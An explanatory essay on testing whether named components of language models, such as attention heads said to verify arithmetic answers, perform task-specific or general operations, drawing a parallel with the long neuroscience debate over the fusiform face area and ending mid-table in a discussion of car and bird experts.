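# How to Test Whether a Model Component Is Specific to a Task or Performs a General Operation

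## What a name for a model component claims

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the internal computations of neural networks to explain how the networks produce their outputs. Much of their work consists of finding parts of a network that contribute to some behaviour and naming them, often after the task in which they were found. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that disabling as few as three attention heads stops a small language model from recognising its own correct answers to an arithmetic puzzle. "Verification head" would be a natural name, but heads of this kind attend to earlier copies of the current token, which many other tasks could use. Does such a part do something specific to checking answers, or something general that checking needs? Neuroscientists have argued for decades over the same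 question about the fusiform face area, a patch of human visual cortex that responds strongly to faces.

### Heads, neurons and features

A large language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token position. Each layer reads these vectors and adds to them. Attention layers move information between positions, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process information within a position (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*).

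An attention layer contains many attention heads that work side by side. Two sets of learned weights govern each head. The query and key weights, or QK circuit, determine where the head looks: how strongly each position attends to each other position. The value and output weights, or OV circuit, determine what the head copies from there. If h(t) is the vector at position t, the head adds to it the sum, over the positions t′ that it can attend to, of

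A(t, t′) · W_O W_V h(t′)

where the attention weight A(t, t′) comes from comparing a query computed from h(t) with a key computed from h(t′), and the weights from any one position add up to 1.

The induction head is the best-known example. When a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, the head attends from the second A to B and copies B forward, which makes B more likely as the next token. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that matches more loosely. In a rhyming text, this head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", because its QK circuit matches a vowel sound at the end of a line instead of a particular word. Its OV circuit then copies the line break, just as a literal induction head would. The two heads would therefore share a name if it described the copying, but not if it described the matching.

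Each neuron in an MLP layer outputs a single number at each position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the ideal case as a neuron whose activation is large at the word "blue" and close to zero otherwise, and where manipulating the neuron shifts the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts. Many neurons instead respond to several concepts that a human would see as unrelated.

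Researchers try to get around this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Each entry is called a feature and ideally stands for one thing. For example, one feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) responds to security vulnerabilities in computer code. But the word "feature" is used loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to neurons, directions in activation space, dictionary entries and parts of a circuit. "Component" is a safer word for any part of a model that researchers study and name, such as a head, a neuron or a sparse autoencoder feature.

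### Ablation and activation patching

Recording a component's activations shows when it responds. To learn whether it matters, researchers interfere with it.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting its output to zero or to its average value. A researcher might ablate one attention head while the model completes "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a drink to", then check whether "Mary" is still the most likely next word.

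Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of named heads, gives the example of running a model on "John and Mary went to the store" and again with "Alice" in place of "Mary". The researcher then replaces each head's activation in the first run with its activation from the second, one head at a time. The heads whose replacement changes the output most are candidates for heads that attend to names.

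The measured effect is the model's score on the unaltered run minus its score on the altered run. The score might be how much higher the model rates the right answer than a wrong one.

### Three claims in one name

A reader may take the name "verification head" to mean that the head matters when the model checks answers, that it matters in no other task, or that it performs a particular computation, such as comparing a result with a target. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

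Barez and colleagues define separate scores for whether a component matters in a task and whether it matters only there. Necessity is the share of the model's performance on the task that disappears when the researcher ablates the component. Specificity is the size of the effect on that task divided by the summed effects on that task and a set of control tasks. Suppose that ablating a head cuts accuracy at checking from 90% to 45%, and that accuracy at copying names out of a passage, the only control task, also falls by 45 points. The head's necessity is 0.5, and its specificity is 45/(45 + 45), also 0.5, because it matters as much in copying as in checking. A head whose ablation lowers accuracy at checking by one point and has no effect on copying has a specificity of 1 but a necessity of only about 0.01. A head that affects nothing satisfies the claim that it matters in no other task, even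 though it does not matter in checking either.

High scores on both measures would still not show what the component computes. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating five "math heads" in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B degrades performance on arithmetic and on word problems from the GSM8K test, while leaving general language abilities largely intact. This is good evidence that the heads matter in mathematics and little outside it. But the ablation could give the same result whether the heads copy numbers from the question, track which operation comes next, or do something nobody has thought of. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call this the gap between causal relevance and causal role: the same intervention effect can fit several accounts of what a component does.

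Conversely, identifying a head's operation does not show how much the model's performance depends on that head or how many tasks use the operation. A researcher may establish that a head matches repeated tokens and then find that ablating it does little harm. Another head may perform the same operation, and Hu and colleagues point out that later components can partly compensate for an ablated head, by an amount that varies from input to input. Token matching might also serve a single task in one model and hundreds in another.

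### Four accounts of a component

Once a component turns out to matter in some task, four accounts of it remain open.

| Account | What it holds | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | The component does something that only the named task requires | A corkscrew, which draws corks and is of little use for anything else |
| General-operation | The component performs the same operation in many tasks, of which the named task is one | A kitchen knife that somebody first saw slicing bread |
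| Gated | The component performs a general operation, but only when a certain task is under way | A fridge light, an ordinary lamp that comes on only when the door is open |
| Polysemantic | The component has several unrelated behaviours | An oven with a clock on its front, which bakes and tells the time |

The gated account is the hardest to deal with, because under it a component can compute something general and still matter in only one task. Removing the lamp from a fridge only makes it harder to find food, even though the lamp gives off ordinary light. If ablating a component harms one task and no others, that rules out a general operation at work in all the tasks tested, but it cannot show whether the component is gated or task-specific.

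Language models contain plausible examples of most of these. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) identifies 79 attention heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model using one task, selecting an item from a list. As the general-operation account predicts, the same heads together also concentrate their attention on the items that meet the stated condition when the condition is a negation, when the task requires logical deduction, and when the model has to find the odd one out.

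*Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (2026) describes a head that behaves quite differently. The paper adapts a model to a text-classification dataset by adjusting the weight of individual attention heads. Some heads gain weight on every dataset, but head 11 of layer 14 gains much weight only on a dataset of web addresses that may be phishing attempts. It attends only to the "Phishing" tokens on that dataset, and its attention has no clear pattern on the others. The head could be task-specific, or it could be gated if it does something with those tokens that any classification task might use. We can't tell which from its attention patterns alone.

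Luger and colleagues give a clear example supporting the polysemantic account. Earlier work had identified a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps compute the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to a previous one. On a wide range of text, the same head also links the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776, and the pieces of long words such as "interpretability".

### Names in current use

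A task-role name, such as "verification head", refers to a task that the component contributes to. An operation name, such as "token-matching head", describes what the component computes from its inputs. Which kind of name a component gets depends partly on how researchers found it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes work that starts with a network's components and identifies their roles from work that starts with a list of roles and looks for components that fill them. The second approach tends to produce task-role names, because researchers chose the role before they found the component.

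The survey by Zheng and colleagues mixes the two kinds of name. It sorts heads into four stages modelled on human problem-solving: recalling knowledge, identifying what is in the context, reasoning, and preparing the expression of an answer. It puts both induction heads and "truthfulness heads" under reasoning. The name "induction head" refers to a rule that anyone can apply to a new text: after A B … A, attend to B and predict it. Truthfulness heads are named for a correlation between their activations and whether the model's answers are true. Shifting those activations in the right direction can improve the answers, but the name doesn't describe what the heads read or write.

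The other head names in the catalogue divide the same way. "Duplicate head" (attends to tokens that occur more than once), "previous head" (picks up the token before the current one) and "successor head" (turns an ordinal into the next one) are operation names. "Accuracy head", "faithfulness head" and "correct letter head" (matches an answer to its option letter in a multiple-choice question) are task-role names. A few names fall in between. Researchers find "negative heads" with a score that measures how much more attention a head gives to the word "No" in the prompt than to the word "Yes", which is narrower than the general tendency to say no that the name suggests.

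Researchers are still coining names of both sorts. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) assigns "cognitive heads" to eight reasoning functions. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) calls heads that register whether a token has already occurred "Bloom filter heads", after a data structure that tests whether an item belongs to a set. An operation name can also be wrong, and the same paper reclassifies one of its heads as a "prefix-attention head".

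Zheng and colleagues list a lack of generalisability across tasks among the field's limitations. Researchers have mostly worked out mechanisms on simple tasks, such as deciding which of two people in a sentence receives something, without validating them on other tasks. The evidence for a name from such a study comes from one setting, but readers will apply the name in many.

### What depends on the name

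Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. By that standard, a component's name is a short prediction of how the component will behave. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) spells out this prediction for the labels that language models write for sparse autoencoder features. If a label describes some content, the feature should respond to that content however it is worded, in Russian as much as in English. Such predictions often fail. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found many features whose automated labels did not match their behaviour, either when they activated or when the researchers used them to steer the model.

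Testing a label only on the kind of data that suggested it will not expose the problem. *Position* (2026), a paper on why AI research should study training, warns that this creates an illusion of understanding. It cites earlier work on the language model BERT, in which neurons appeared to encode simple concepts partly because the datasets examined were so narrow. Luger and colleagues similarly write that an attention head's behaviour across all kinds of text "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests".

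What a name claims matters more when somebody builds on the component. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes the hope that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety", showing whether a model that looked safe in training will be safe in use. It notes that this requires the analysis to hold on unfamiliar inputs. Its evidence is encouraging but "very preliminary". The security-vulnerability feature responds to both abstract discussion of vulnerabilities and flawed code, and features learned from text alone also respond to images.

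Suppose a developer monitors a model's "verification heads" to find out whether it has confirmed an answer before giving it. If the heads are specific to verification, their activity indicates that the model is checking an answer. If they match tokens in general, they will also be active whenever a number recurs in an invoice, and they may be inactive while the model checks a proof, where there is no earlier copy of the answer to match.

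An edit runs the same risk. Barez and colleagues caution that an intervention that steers one model's behaviour on one task may not transfer to another model or setting. If the "verification heads" perform a general token-matching operation, a developer who strengthens them to make the model more careful would strengthen token matching wherever the model relies on it, including in tasks that nobody tested because they seemed unrelated to verification.

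## Heads said to check answers

Two studies from 2025 searched small language models for the parts that check arithmetic answers. Both found attention heads that matter for the check and that respond when one number in the text repeats another. To find out whether these heads do anything specific to checking or only detect repeated numbers, a researcher has to write down what each explanation predicts, find inputs on which the predictions differ, and run the model on those inputs.

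### Three heads in a CountDown model

CountDown is a puzzle in which the player combines a few given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, to solve it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs instead of giving it worked solutions to imitate. The trained model writes out its attempts in a chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model produces before its final answer, and it always uses the same layout. After each attempt it writes "(this works)" if the result matches the target or, for a target of 46, "(not 46)" if it doesn't. This layout helped the researchers because it puts the verdict on every attempt in a predictable place.

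Lee and colleagues began with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a weighted sum of the entries in a model's internal vectors. Their probes could distinguish attempts that had reached the target from those that had not. A probe's weights also define a direction, which researchers can add to the model's vectors to see what changes. Lee and colleagues give two examples, only as illustrations. In one, the target was 46 and the model reached 52, but with the direction added it wrote "Yes, we got it!" In the other, the altered model wavered between accepting and rejecting the same wrong result.

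A probe can show that a model has information about correctness without showing that the model uses it to find better answers. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on a version of CountDown with explicit backtracking. As the working went on, probes predicted more accurately whether the final answer would be correct. But none of the directions the researchers added to the activations consistently improved the model's reasoning.

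Lee and colleagues used the probe to find neurons in the MLP layers whose output vectors lie close to words such as "success" or "incorrect". They then looked for attention heads that might drive these neurons. When the model has just written a correct result, 33 of its 576 heads put at least 10% of their attention on the target number in the question.

In the main experiment, the researchers switched these heads off by setting their output weights to zero each time the model was about to write a verdict. The test set had 300 puzzles that the model had originally solved and accepted. With all 33 heads off, the model almost always rejected its own correct solution and kept searching. To find a smaller set, the researchers ranked the heads by how strongly their output weights feed the "success" neurons. Switching off three heads, all in layer 17, was enough to produce the same effect. In most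 cases, the activations of the "success" neurons fell to around zero or below.

Other ways of ranking the heads gave sets of eight or 17 that, like these three, stop the model from accepting correct answers. One head, number 14 in layer 17, is in every set that Lee and colleagues list.

For comparison, they switched off randomly drawn sets of 33 heads and of three heads, averaging the results over five draws of each size. This tests whether removing any three heads would disrupt the verdict. But switching off a head that only brings in information needed for checking could also disrupt it. Most randomly drawn heads don't look at the target number, so the comparison can't distinguish such a head from one that checks answers.

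The experiment has two more gaps. The researchers switched the heads off only when the model gave its verdict, so they could not detect anything the heads do earlier in the puzzle or in other texts. Every test case also contained a correct solution, so the results show that the model needs the heads to accept a right answer, but not whether it needs them to reject a wrong one. Perhaps the model writes "not" by default whenever it gets no signal of a match.

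Lee and colleagues also tested the original Qwen2.5-3B, which had no CountDown training but can solve the puzzles if the prompt includes five worked examples. As before, removing the 33 heads almost always made the model reject a correct solution, at least at first. Removing the three heads had a weaker effect. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened a mechanism the model already had. This fits the general-operation account, since the heads presumably did something useful before the CountDown training. But it is weak evidence, because a model can also learn to check answers from ordinary text.

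The results are less clear in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a larger model that reasons about many kinds of problem. Lowering the attention threshold to 5% picked out 552 of its 1,920 heads. With those heads turned off, the model usually rejected a correct solution and then corrected itself, writing for example "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." It seems to have another way to reach the verdict. A threshold of 2.5% turned off even more heads, and the model more often abandoned the required layout altogether. Some of those heads may therefore do other work, although turning off hundreds of heads could disrupt almost anything.

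### What the heads can match

Lee and colleagues call their heads "previous-token heads", meaning that they attend to previous occurrences of the current token. That name usually refers to heads that attend to the token just before the current one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) sets out the standard definitions, which would make these duplicate-token heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how the small model GPT-2 works out which person in a sentence receives something, also uses that term. The usual name makes the three CountDown heads sound much less like specialists in verification.

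CountDown suits heads of this kind because the prompt contains the number that a correct attempt must reach. The model can check its result against that number, which Lee and colleagues call context-based verification. They contrast this with prior-based verification, which relies on general knowledge. To reject "The capital of Australia is Sydney", for example, a model has to use what it learned in training, because the sentence doesn't contain the correct answer. Lee and colleagues speculate that similar internal directions serve both kinds of checking, but they studied only context-based verification.

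A model can check "5 + 8 = 16" by redoing the sum or by comparing 16 with another number in the text that should match it. If the text contains such a number, a correct verdict doesn't show which method the model used.

### The same wrong number twice

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) separated these two ways of checking. They gave four small models a word problem and a finished solution. In a typical prompt, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The solution calculates that 5 + 8 = 13 and concludes that Jane has 13 apples. The prompt ends with "The above reasoning is", and the model should continue with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". In the faulty versions, either the sum or the conclusion contains a wrong number, such as 16.

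The models did fairly well to very well on these prompts. But every faulty version contains two numbers that should match and don't, so a model could reject the solution by adding 5 and 8 or just by comparing 16 with 13.

The researchers looked for each model's error-detection circuit, a small set of connections between components that reproduces the behaviour by itself. Patching every connection in turn would take too long, so they used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each patch from the model's gradients. For each of eight sentence templates, analysed separately, between 100 and 900 connections were enough to reproduce almost exactly how the model's scores for "valid" and "invalid" differ between sound and faulty solutions. Most of the important connections lie in the middle layers, at the position of the number in the conclusion.

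The circuits for the two kinds of error overlap heavily. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the 49 connections they share recover about 80% of the difference on their own. In Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, the circuits share only 20 connections, which recover just under half.

Several heads in the circuits link equal digits. For example, head 2 of layer 12 in Qwen-2.5-1.5B attends from the number in the conclusion back to the number in the sum when the two agree. The Qwen models split 13 into two tokens, 1 and 3. All the numbers compared lie between 10 and 19, so their first digits match even in faulty solutions. In those solutions, the head still links the first digits but no longer links the second digits. The head seems to respond to matching tokens, with no sign that it treats 13 as a quantity.

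Bertolazzi and colleagues call these consistency heads because they respond to surface agreement between the numbers in a solution. They also found heads that attend strongly when the numbers differ, which simple duplicate-token matching cannot explain.

One control puts the same wrong number in the equation and the final answer, as in "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples." A head that helped the model judge the arithmetic should respond to this as an error, but the head in layer 12 links both pairs of digits, just as it does in an error-free solution, and the models mostly accept the answer.

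| Model | Pairs judged correctly, wrong sum only | Pairs judged correctly, same wrong number twice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 41.0% |

Each pair consists of an invalid solution and a valid one, and the model has to judge both correctly. Guessing at random would get 25% of the pairs right, and always answering "valid" would get none. Three of the four models are closer to always answering "valid" than to guessing. All four can do the arithmetic, since they gave the correct result every time when the researchers cut the prompt off at the equals sign.

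The researchers next tested whether the heads influence the verdict. They ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on solutions in which the same wrong number appeared twice, and replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads with patterns from solutions in which only the sum was wrong. The model then detected the error much more often. For comparison, they patched six randomly chosen heads. Similar patches to two to six consistency heads also raised accuracy in the other three models.

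The patch copies a mismatch signal from a prompt in which the numbers do not match. The verdict depends on that signal, but the patched model still has not computed that 5 + 8 is not 16. The researchers also multiplied the replacement patterns by a factor of between 3.1 and 3.4, so the size of the effect should be treated with some caution. The comparison with random heads is loose because the six consistency heads are all in layers 12 and 13, while the random heads come from layers 1 to 27. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) calls for matched controls, evaluated on data that was not used to choose the heads.

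Models that can add may accept a wrong sum because the correct one becomes available only after the layers that check it. Linear probes could read the correct sum from Qwen-2.5-1.5B's vectors only in the higher layers, but the consistency heads are in the middle layers. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar delay. Its detectors of arithmetic mistakes in a model's written working stay near chance until about layer 15, then rise to between 80% and 90% accuracy.

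Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation by making the result available in an earlier layer. They added the model's layer 22 vector at the first digit of the stated sum to the layer 1 vector at the second digit. Accuracy improved by around 81% on solutions with the same wrong number twice, and did not drop much on solutions where only the sum was wrong. Llama-3.2-3B gained less from a similar change. We would expect this improvement if the consistency heads compare whatever numbers reach them and the change gave them the correct one. But the added vector could have affected the verdict by some other path, so the experiment doesn't show that those heads caused the improvement.

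The control is strong evidence that consistency heads don't judge whether arithmetic is right. It can't show whether they match numbers in all kinds of text or only while the model is checking a solution.

### Checks with nothing to match

Models can also check an answer when the text contains no other copy to compare it with. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked Google's Gemma 3 27B trivia questions, then showed the model its own answers and asked whether they were right. It confirmed 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. The model is far from reliable at this, but it does distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and it has to use its own knowledge to do so.

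Much of the information about whether the answer is right is present at the line break just after it, before the model reads the request to check it. When the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with uninformative averages, the model lost almost all of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break in layer 30 alone brought back about 74% of that ability. Removing only the activations at the line break did not reduce it, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information. The main findings also held in a smaller Qwen model, and the probe results held on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another.

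Kumaran and colleagues patched whole vectors at chosen positions, so their results don't identify the heads that put the information there. They discuss earlier work on consistency heads but don't test those heads. A useful follow-up would test whether any consistency heads help put the information at those positions.

The forum post *The Termination Circuit: How Reasoning Models Stop Thinking* examines when Qwen3-1.7B stops reasoning and gives its answer, and describes a check that seems to use a value the model has computed itself. Once the model had done enough working to determine the answer, the author inserted a sentence stating that answer into the working. The model stopped at once in 94% of cases, but in only 8% when the sentence gave a different number. The author attributes the decision to stop mainly to a few MLP layers near the end of the network and reports that attention heads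 contribute very little.

Token matching could still play a part. By the time the model has reached the answer, its working may already contain that number, which a duplicate-token head could match. The small contribution from attention heads is only their direct effect on the decision to stop, and heads can also act indirectly, as they do in CountDown through later MLP layers.

Verification again involved different components in a puzzle without arithmetic. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* studied OpenAI's gpt-oss models on a version of the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves discs between pegs. It traced verification to a small set of "experts", which are alternative MLP blocks. The model uses only a few of these blocks for each token. Parts that share a name such as "verification component" may therefore have little in common.

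### Predictions that could separate the accounts

Neither of the 2025 studies tested its heads outside the kind of arithmetic in which it found them. Lee and colleagues changed the model but used the same puzzle. Bertolazzi and colleagues used only sums of two single-digit numbers throughout, including in the appendices, and left other domains, such as logical reasoning, to future work. The "verification heads" and "consistency heads" have not yet been tested on text with nothing to check, or on checks that don't involve numbers.

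The first of those tests would take little work and has a precedent. *Interpretability in the Wild* ran GPT-2 on random tokens followed by the same tokens again, and measured how strongly each head attended from a token to its earlier copy. Two heads it had named duplicate-token heads in its sentence task were among the three highest scorers. A third such head failed the test, and in ordinary text it turned out to link repeated tokens when they were names. A head that matches only numbers could likewise fail on random tokens, so a test of the arithmetic heads should repeat numbers.

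*HeadMem* (2026) applied the same kind of test to "retrieval heads", named for finding relevant passages in a long text. In a Llama model and a Mistral model, the 16 heads it examined tended, as a group, to attend to the token after a match, which is the pattern of an induction head.

The claim that the arithmetic heads are for verification predicts little until someone defines verification. Suppose the task-specific account is that the heads only help judge whether an answer is right, by whatever means. If they are inactive while the model checks a fact about geography, a defender could reply that they verify only numerical answers. That may be true, but it is a narrower claim, and a test of it is more informative if the defender states the claim before seeing the result.

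On the general-operation account, the heads might attend from any number to an earlier copy of it and output a signal that a copy exists. On the gated account, they do this only while the model is checking something. On the polysemantic account, they might link matching numbers in arithmetic checks and do unrelated things elsewhere.

Three inputs would help to separate these accounts:

- **A repeated number with nothing to check.** A delivery note gives the same order number at the top and at the bottom, and nobody asks about it.
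- **A check that needs recomputation.** The solution states that 5 + 8 = 16 and concludes that Jane has 16 apples. In CountDown, the equivalent would be a line of working that arrives at the target through a mistake.
- **A non-numerical check.** The model has to judge the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney", with no correct answer in the text.

A factorial design varies matching and checking independently. For example, the delivery note involves a match but no check, and the sentence about Australia involves only a check. The result for the consistency heads on the apples example already contradicts the task-specific account in the table.

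| Account | Repeated number, nothing to check | Check that needs recomputation | Non-numerical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | The head does not link the two copies | The head responds differently to a repeated 16 than to a repeated 13 | The head takes part, and removing it makes verdicts worse |
| General-operation | The head links the two copies | The head links the copies and responds alike to 16 and 13 | The head finds nothing to match, and removing it makes no difference |
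| Gated | The head does not link the two copies | The head links the copies and responds alike to 16 and 13 | The head finds nothing to match, and removing it makes no difference |
| Polysemantic | The head may respond, but for a reason unrelated to matching | The head links the copies and responds alike to 16 and 13 | The head may respond, but for a reason unrelated to checking |

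## The dispute over the fusiform face area

The fusiform face area (FFA), on the underside of the human brain, is named after the task in which researchers noticed it, as the "verification head" is. Neuroscientists have argued for nearly thirty years about what the area does, and they have tested it with houses, hands, cars, birds and invented creatures. That is a much wider range of inputs than researchers have tried on the arithmetic heads.

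Kanwisher and Yovel's review *The fusiform face area* (2006) describes the two main positions and argues for one of them. The face-specificity hypothesis, a task-specific account, holds that the brain has mechanisms dedicated to perceiving faces and that the FFA is one of them. The expertise hypothesis, a general-operation account, holds that the FFA tells apart the members of any category that share a basic layout, provided that the viewer has had a lot of practice with that category. On this account, faces activate the FFA in nearly everyone because nearly everyone is an expert on faces, and a keen birdwatcher's FFA should respond to birds in a way that other people's does not.

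Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity, in blocks of tissue called voxels, usually a few millimetres across. Each voxel contains a very large number of neurons, so the scanner records their combined activity and can't show what any one neuron is doing.

### Ruling out simpler explanations

In *The fusiform face area*, Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) scanned 15 people looking at faces and at assorted common objects. In 12 of them, an area in the fusiform gyrus was significantly more active for faces. That comparison alone leaves open many possible explanations. Faces belong to living things, attract attention, and have a characteristic arrangement of light and dark. People also tend to identify faces individually but objects only by kind.

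The researchers therefore used the comparison only as a localizer, a contrast between two sets of stimuli that picks out the voxels responding more to the first. After finding the area in each person, they measured how those voxels responded to new stimuli. Five people took the first two tests in the table, and another five took the test comparing faces with hands.

| Comparison | Rival explanation |
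|---|---|
| Two-tone images of faces, intact or scrambled | The area responds to patches of light and dark |
| Faces or houses, seen from the front | The area responds to any series of similar things from one category |
| Faces with the hair hidden, or hands | The area responds to anything living or human |
| Faces or hands, while watching for immediate repeats | Faces attract more attention, or people identify only faces individually |

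The area responded more strongly to faces in every test. Kanwisher and colleagues concluded that it is selectively involved in perceiving faces.

Later experiments made it even less likely that simple visual features explain the area's response. Kanwisher and Yovel report that the area also responds to profiles, line drawings and the faces of cats. When researchers show a face to one eye and something else to the other, people see the two images alternately, and the area is more active while they see the face, even though the images reaching the eyes don't change.

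The repeat-spotting task was a weaker control, because the researchers had not made it equally difficult for faces and hands. Isabel Gauthier and Michael Tarr, the leading advocates of the expertise hypothesis, also objected that each picture appeared for only half a second. That may be long enough to identify a face but not a hand, because people rarely practise identifying hands.

Yovel and Kanwisher controlled for difficulty in a 2004 study. They made pairs of faces that differed either in the eyes and mouth or in the spacing between them, and pairs of houses that differed either in the windows and doors or in their spacing. They adjusted the pictures until people did equally well with faces and houses, and told people which kind of difference to look for. The FFA still responded about three times as strongly to faces as to houses. This is strong evidence against the individuation hypothesis,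 which says the area responds whenever people distinguish between similar members of a category. It is much weaker evidence against the expertise hypothesis, because most people have little practice at telling houses apart by the spacing of their windows.

### Training people on greebles

The expertise hypothesis grew out of a 1986 report by Diamond and Carey that dog experts have particular trouble recognising dogs upside down. Until then, this difficulty had seemed typical of faces. Harel, Kravitz and Baker (2013), in *Beyond perceptual expertise*, list the three conditions that Diamond and Carey thought necessary for the effect. The members of the category must share an arrangement of parts, they must differ in the spacing of those parts, and the viewer must have enough experience to use those differences. Such a viewer supposedly stops examining the parts one by one and takes in the whole,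 which psychologists call holistic processing. Kanwisher and Yovel reply that nobody had published a replication of the dog result, and that one extensive attempt had failed.

Gauthier and Tarr created experts from scratch using greebles, computer-generated objects with a large central body and several small protrusions. The shape of the body determines a greeble's "family", and the protrusions distinguish individuals within a family. In an experiment published in 1999, they and their colleagues trained five adults for about seven hours, until the participants could identify an individual greeble as quickly as its family. The time participants took to recognise an individual fell from 1,150 to 450 milliseconds.

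The researchers scanned these people before, during and after training, as the participants judged whether two faces or two greebles were the same. They measured expert processing as the activity for upright pictures minus the activity for upside-down ones. The two versions contain the same features, but people had practised only with the upright greebles. At first this difference was much larger for faces than for greebles. By the end of training, the gap between faces and greebles in the right FFA had shrunk sevenfold and was no longer statistically significant.

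In a second test, people only looked at the pictures. The researchers reported that greebles activated the area in trained people and not in novices, but the result depended on how they summarised the scans. When they added up the voxels' statistical scores, the two groups responded almost identically to greebles (12.7 and 12.1), and differed mainly because the novices responded more to faces. When they used the highest-scoring voxel instead, the trained group responded more to greebles than the novices did (1.61 against 0.96). Each group had only six people, and Gauthier was in the trained group.

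Kanwisher and Yovel object that the researchers defined the FFA as a square more than a centimetre across, which would include neighbouring tissue that may respond to bodies. They also argue that the summed scores could rise because responses became less variable, not stronger, and that subtracting the response to upside-down greebles hides how strong the response to upright ones was. The 1999 paper partly addresses this last objection by reporting a significant rise for upright greebles compared with a blank screen, but it doesn't give the size of the rise.

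Greebles also look somewhat like faces or bodies. If they activate the area for that reason, the result doesn't support the expertise hypothesis. Tarr and Gauthier replied that people can see the resemblance before any training, but the area responds only after training. They also tested a patient known as CK, who can recognise faces but has great difficulty with objects. He did no better with greebles than with other objects, even when they told him to think of the greebles as faces or little people.

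A better test would use objects that nobody mistakes for faces. Kanwisher and Yovel cite three studies in which people trained for many hours on such objects. None found a significant increase in the FFA, but all three found an increase in the lateral occipital complex, a nearby region that responds to the shapes of objects in general. These results favour face-specificity, although a defender of the expertise hypothesis can argue that the training was too short or of the wrong kind.

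In 2011, Brants and colleagues trained eight people on greebles and found that, even before training, the FFA responded more to upright greebles than to upside-down ones. They concluded that people had seen greebles as faces all along. In *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) suspected that Brants and colleagues had not used the original training method. They trained 16 students with one of two methods, each with ten sessions of about 40 minutes. One group learned to classify greebles by gender, family and individual. The other group used the method that Liu and colleagues attribute to Brants, which skipped the family level, taught more names and included greebles without names.

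The FFA's response to greebles increased after training, but only in the first group. The greebles were asymmetric, which removes one possible reason for seeing them as faces, but not all of them. The evidence for the expertise hypothesis is modest, because each group had eight people and the result depends on the details of the training.

The same study also casts doubt on a measure that both sides had used, the difference between the FFA's responses to upright and upside-down pictures. Liu and colleagues found no clear difference for either greebles or faces, and in about half of the face studies they list, the difference was not significant. This weakens both Brants and colleagues' argument and the main result of 1999, which relied on a similar comparison.

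### Experts on cars and birds

A few hours with greebles is very little practice compared with a lifetime of seeing faces. For a study published in 2000, Gauthier and colleagues recruited 11 car experts and 8 bird experts, who had around 20 years' experience on average. Each group served as a control for the other. If birds activated the FFA because they have faces, for example, they should activate it in car experts too.

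As predicted, the right FFA was relatively more active for cars in the car experts and for birds in the bird experts. The pattern held when the researchers kept only the most strongly face-selective voxels, typically three per person. They calculated that expertise accounted for about a third of the difference between the area's responses to faces and to ordinary objects.

Kanwisher and Yovel doubted that the effect had much to do with recognising cars or birds. One later study replicated it, another found only a marginal trend, and a third found no effect. Even where the effect appeared, the FFA responded at least twice as strongly to faces as to any object of expertise. Expertise also increased activity outside the FFA, sometimes more than inside it.

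They proposed attention as the explanation, because car enthusiasts look at cars with more interest than other people do and attention increases activity in many visual areas. One could test this with a task that forces everyone to pay attention. In the 2000 study, people watched for repeats of either the picture or its location on the screen. Before the scan, the researchers had measured how much better each person was at matching birds than at matching cars.

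| Task in the scanner | Correlation with skill, car experts | Correlation with skill, bird experts |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for a repeated location | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Watch for a repeated picture | 0.10 | 0.004 |

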